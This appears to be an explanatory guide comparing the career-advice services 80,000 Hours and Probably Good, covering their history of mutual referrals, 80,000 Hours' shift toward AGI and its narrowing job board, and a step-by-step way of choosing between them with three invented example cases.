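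The first two rows give a fair idea of relative size, even though the figures are from different years. 80,000 Hours is much larger than Probably Good, with about six times as many clicks on its job board.

The two organizations' career outcomes aren't comparable. 80,000 Hours includes fellowships, volunteer positions and scholarships in its job-board placements, while Probably Good counts moves into careers without explaining which ones qualify. 80,000 Hours also thinks it misses many placements because it hears about them late or never. Its survey usefully asks employers, who can compare the board's applicants with others, but they may not know whether a candidate would have found the vacancy anyway.

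Dividing each organization's spending by its outcomes wouldn't be a fair comparison either. 80,000 Hours spent about $10.4 million in 2024, but part of that paid for a podcast that people listened to or watched for about 370,000 hours that year, and nobody knows how many careers it changed. The organizations also have different goals. Someone who moves from consulting into global health is a clear success for Probably Good, whereas 80,000 Hours now puts its proactive effort into helping people work on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

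Probably Good could fairly easily run a similar survey of employers. Links from its job board already carry a tag that lets employers see which applications came from the board, and it has asked employers to add "Probably Good" to the question on their forms that asks where applicants heard of the job.

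## How to choose between Probably Good and 80,000 Hours

Each organization has long told people when to use the other, but the advice has changed a lot. In 2021, Probably Good thought nearly everyone should start with 80,000 Hours. By July 2026, 80,000 Hours was referring people who wanted senior global health jobs to other job boards, including Probably Good's.

### Referrals up to 2024

In March 2021, Omer and Sella Nevo asked forum users for feedback on a preliminary site (*Early Alpha Version of the Probably Good Website*, 2021). The beta version in October had more than twice as much content, and Probably Good wanted people to share it. Even so, Probably Good said that the vast majority of people would benefit more from seeing 80,000 Hours first. It recommended its own site as an extra resource, and as a first introduction only for people with a specific reason to hesitate over 80,000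 Hours, such as an aversion to longtermism.

This advice was based largely on quality. Probably Good called 80,000 Hours "unparalleled" and its own site fairly preliminary, so the advice was likely to change as Probably Good's site improved, even if neither organization changed its views.

80,000 Hours didn't seem to mind the overlap. In *80k would be happy to see more projects in the careers space*, Hutchinson (2022) wrote that some people avoided starting careers projects because they thought 80,000 Hours had the subject covered or would resent them. She compared this to Harvard giving up physics research because MIT was already doing it. Omer Nevo replied that he and his brother had shared these worries, but that the 80,000 Hours staff had been very supportive and given them practical help. Hutchinson wasn't neutral, since she had been on Probably Good's advisory board, and she spoke mainly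 for the one-on-one team she ran.

By the time of *New core career advice series from Probably Good!* (2024), Probably Good had narrowed its referral to 80,000 Hours from the "vast majority" to committed longtermists. Its reason was now that 80,000 Hours had specialized more in these causes, though Probably Good said it supported them too.

### 80,000 Hours' turn to AGI

*80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (80,000 Hours and Niel Bowerman, 20 March 2025) announced that the organization would put its proactive effort into helping the arrival of AGI go well. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but its staff would now do less work on other problems.

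Staff at 80,000 Hours thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. Laws and norms around AI were still forming, so there was a chance to influence them. The organization also had too few writers and researchers to cover AI safety well, and every article on another subject took time away from it.

The old articles and podcast episodes would stay up, but 80,000 Hours would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI. It said it was glad that Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good existed. Two weeks later, Bowerman, the chief executive, said that about 80% of podcast episodes would be about AI, up from about 40%. Advisers would still speak to people interested in other top problems, but would be more selective about them. The job board would rely more on outside evaluators, such as the charity evaluator GiveWell, to find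 jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. Bowerman expected worse coverage where no good evaluator existed.

A forum user called Rockwell thought 80,000 Hours' new focus on AI was valuable but was sad to lose the old organization. Rockwell argued that 80,000 Hours had built up thirteen years of experience, trust and search rankings, that smaller projects couldn't replace it in the short term, and that it would have been better to launch the AI work under another name. Rockwell also doubted that the change was best even for AI, arguing that if transformative AI (AI that changes society on a huge scale) was five years away, the world needed experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics to do their best work now, whether or not they believed the forecast.

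Cody Fenwick replied for 80,000 Hours that work on nuclear and biological risks was still in scope where it helped with the risks around advanced AI. The organization had considered a separate AI website and might still create one, but it had to decide how to use its existing staff and site, and the site didn't reflect how urgent the staff thought AI was. Fenwick also thought the loss was smaller than Rockwell feared, because the general career guide would remain, people who doubted the AI forecasts could use the older material, and 80,000 Hours had been open about its ranking for years.

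Fenwick explained well why 80,000 Hours should focus on AI if its staff are right about the stakes. But he didn't show that anyone else could soon do the broader work, which was Rockwell's main worry. Zachary Robinson, who runs CEA, wanted that work to continue but said CEA lacked the staff for much of it. He called Probably Good a "natural home" for many of these activities.

Probably Good restarted its one-on-one advice four weeks after the announcement. This advice and its larger job board fill part of the gap, but newcomers are still probably less likely to have heard of it than of 80,000 Hours.

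80,000 Hours has since moved its AGI forecast back a little. In early 2026 it changed "AGI by 2030" to "AGI within the next decade" in the version of the announcement on its own site, *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. It still considers 2030 plausible, but now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gives neither period more than a 50% chance.

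80,000 Hours kept its focus on AI in its May 2026 strategy, calling the largest risks from advanced AI the world's most pressing problems "by a considerable margin" (80,000 Hours, 2026). It said it would change its work if it stopped believing this. In 2025, a forum user had asked for a firmer commitment, such as returning to broader work if AI missed a chosen benchmark by 2030, but the 2026 strategy includes no such test.

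### The job board narrows further

In July 2026, 80,000 Hours stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. Conor Barnes, who manages the job board, explained in *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) that AI had progressed faster than he expected that year, and that he thought experienced people would do significantly more good in jobs related to transformative AI. The change did not affect jobs in biosecurity, nuclear security and building effective altruism.

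80,000 Hours kept entry-level and junior jobs in the three restricted areas on its board, partly because people can learn useful skills in them. Barnes hopes that people who take these jobs will later work on AI, but acknowledges that employers see the jobs differently. A listing for a junior job at a malaria charity doesn't necessarily mean that 80,000 Hours recommends a lifelong career in global health.

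Barnes considered the objection that some people are better suited to other causes. He replied that fit usually depends on the type of role, since every cause needs people in operations, strategy and communications. This argument is reasonable for an operations manager, but much less so for a midwife or a malaria researcher, whose skills are harder to transfer to another cause.

He also reported that about 88% of the board's users since the 2025 change had clicked only or mostly on AI-relevant jobs, while 8% had clicked only or mostly on other jobs. These figures suggest that few current users will miss the senior jobs. They are weaker evidence of what a wider audience wants, because people looking for other work may already have left.

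Barnes said that 80,000 Hours could be wrong about this. It now links more prominently to other job boards, including Probably Good's, and has coordinated with them so that those boards can keep supporting the employers 80,000 Hours used to list.

### Which job board to use

The same month, a reader of Hasselblad's announcement about CEA's Opportunities Board asked where Probably Good fitted in. Probably Good suggested a division between the three boards. Barnes broadly agreed and added Animal Advocacy Careers for animal welfare jobs.

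| What someone wants | Recommended board |
|---|---|
| Jobs in AI safety and policy | 80,000 Hours |
| Jobs in various causes, with more confidence in their impact | CEA's Opportunities Board, or Probably Good's highlighted roles |
| The widest range of jobs across causes | Probably Good |

Barnes described his own board slightly differently, as one for people who want the best opportunities in light of transformative AI arriving in the coming years, including jobs that build skills for later. People who are unsure about that timing would find more variety elsewhere.

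Jian Xin Lim, the Cambridge organizer who had questioned the need for Probably Good's job board, preferred a single board because recommending several made his one-on-one meetings harder. CEA's board also listed most of the full-time jobs from 80,000 Hours.

Probably Good defended its wider range of jobs. It also pointed out that both it and 80,000 Hours offered custom email alerts and were stricter about removing expired listings, though it expected these differences to shrink. Barnes apologized for the inconvenience but was glad that several boards existed with different philosophies. He thought the boards might become more different as 80,000 Hours added features.

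Lim's approach makes sense for a first meeting with someone who has no particular plans, because CEA's board gives them a manageable sample. It works less well for someone whose profession or country is poorly represented among the highlighted employers. An organizer's choice of board also matters because 48% of visitors to CEA's board weren't using other popular boards, such as those of Probably Good and 80,000 Hours.

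### A procedure for choosing

The same division works reasonably well for articles and advising calls:

1. If you want to work on AI, or might if someone gave you a good argument for it, start with 80,000 Hours. If you have chosen another cause, start with Probably Good or a specialist such as Animal Advocacy Careers. If you are undecided, use both.
2. Check your level of experience. Don't rely on 80,000 Hours' job board for mid-career or senior jobs in global health, animal welfare or climate change.
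3. Check whether the advice fits your country and profession, and ask someone who works there about anything local.
4. Check when the author last updated the page, and compare its claims about hiring, pay and qualifications with current job listings.

Three invented cases show how this could work.

A 30-year-old software engineer in Toronto expects AGI within ten years and wants to reduce its risks. She should start with 80,000 Hours, and Probably Good would tell her the same. Besides its job board and calls with advisers, 80,000 Hours has a beta portal that recommends jobs and tracks applications, and a chatbot that helps people prepare for their calls.

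The engineer will also have to decide whether she is willing to work for a company building AGI. In the 2025 discussion, Geoffrey Miller argued that 80,000 Hours had done a lot of harm by encouraging people to join AI companies and improve them from within. He wanted it to campaign for a halt to AGI development. Arden Koehler replied for 80,000 Hours that work on how a pause could happen was in scope. She was less pessimistic than Miller about AGI going well, but more pessimistic about getting the whole world to stop. Reading both sides before she applies would help the engineer decide.

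Probably Good could help her if she struggles to get hired or finds she doesn't want this kind of work. Another commenter, huw, thought they might be decent at AI safety but had avoided it because they expected it to "totally fry" their nerves. Koehler said this sort of problem was one reason 80,000 Hours didn't recommend the work to everyone.

The engineer could use Probably Good without giving up her forecast. In May 2026, Probably Good wrote that AI matching or exceeding human intelligence could "very plausibly" arrive within the next decade. The two organizations' stated timelines are fairly close. They differ more over how far an adviser should steer people toward AI because of those timelines.

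A 41-year-old public health officer in Ghana has fifteen years' experience and wants to stay in global health. She fits 80,000 Hours' target audience, which now includes English speakers around the world, typically aged 18 to 45. But its job board no longer lists jobs at her level in her field, and its staff do little research on careers like hers.

She should start with Probably Good. She can filter its job board by location and cause and set up an alert. She should include roles that aren't highlighted, because the staff may not know some good Ghanaian employers well. If few suitable jobs appear, she can use the career guide to compare employers she finds herself. In an early comment for Probably Good, Sella Nevo said that people had very little guidance if they were outside the "very few" countries that effective altruist organizations focused on.

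Neither organization is likely to know much about local pay, licensing or which ministries are good to work for. Her colleagues can tell her more. A local effective altruism group might also help. Nevo saw such groups as the main providers of personalized advice in new communities.

If her work involves detecting outbreaks, however, she should check both job boards, because 80,000 Hours still lists biosecurity jobs at every level. If she read only what 80,000 Hours says about global health, she could miss a senior job she was well qualified for.

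A recent graduate who is drawn to animal welfare, global health and AI, and doesn't know how to choose between them, should use both organizations. The graduate could start with Probably Good's core advice series, which has seven articles of about five minutes each and can be read in an evening. The next step could be the May 2026 edition of 80,000 Hours' career guide, which has a chapter on why the organization considers AI the most pressing issue.

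If he used only 80,000 Hours, he would hear a strong case for one answer from people who already believe it. He might never face the best argument for changing his mind if he used only Probably Good. It would help him to list what he would have to believe for AI to be his best option, such as that AGI is likely to come soon and that someone with his skills could make a difference, and then check which of these he believes.

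He should also apply for a call with both. If the advisers disagree, he needs to find out why. He can settle a disagreement about whether a charity is hiring by asking the charity. If they disagree about how much animals matter compared with future generations, he will have to use his own judgment, and he may still be unsure when he needs a job. In that case, an operations or communications role would let him build skills he could use in any of the three causes.

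### What goes wrong with a poor match

People who recommend a career advice service can unintentionally send others to one that doesn't suit them. Noah Birnbaum, who helped run the effective altruism group at the University of Chicago, said in the 2025 discussion that the group's introductory course ended by asking participants to sign up for a call with 80,000 Hours. The organizers had presented the calls as good for all sorts of careers, and had become uncomfortable with this even before the new strategy. Another commenter, Nick Laing, said that sending people there for general advice now felt like "a bit of a bait and switch".

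Neel Nanda thought the change was an improvement, because it is more honest for an organization with strong views to announce them than to appear open to everything. But a student who signs up because an organizer told them to may not have read the announcement, so the organizer needs to explain the focus. Jess Binksmith of 80,000 Hours suggested offering students a choice of advisers and being clear about what each might overlook.

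Old pages can mislead people in ways that are harder to notice. 80,000 Hours has kept its articles on other causes online, and Fenwick was right that they can still be useful. The arguments for working on factory farming don't change much from year to year, but details such as which charities are hiring, how much funding a field has and which qualifications employers want can go out of date quickly. Someone could spend two years on a master's degree because an old article mentioned a shortage of people with that training, then graduate to find that the shortage had ended.

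Probably Good's pages can also go out of date, and its small team has many to maintain because it covers many causes. Before paying for a degree or leaving a job because of an article from either organization, it is worth asking two or three people who recently hired for the role whether its advice still holds.
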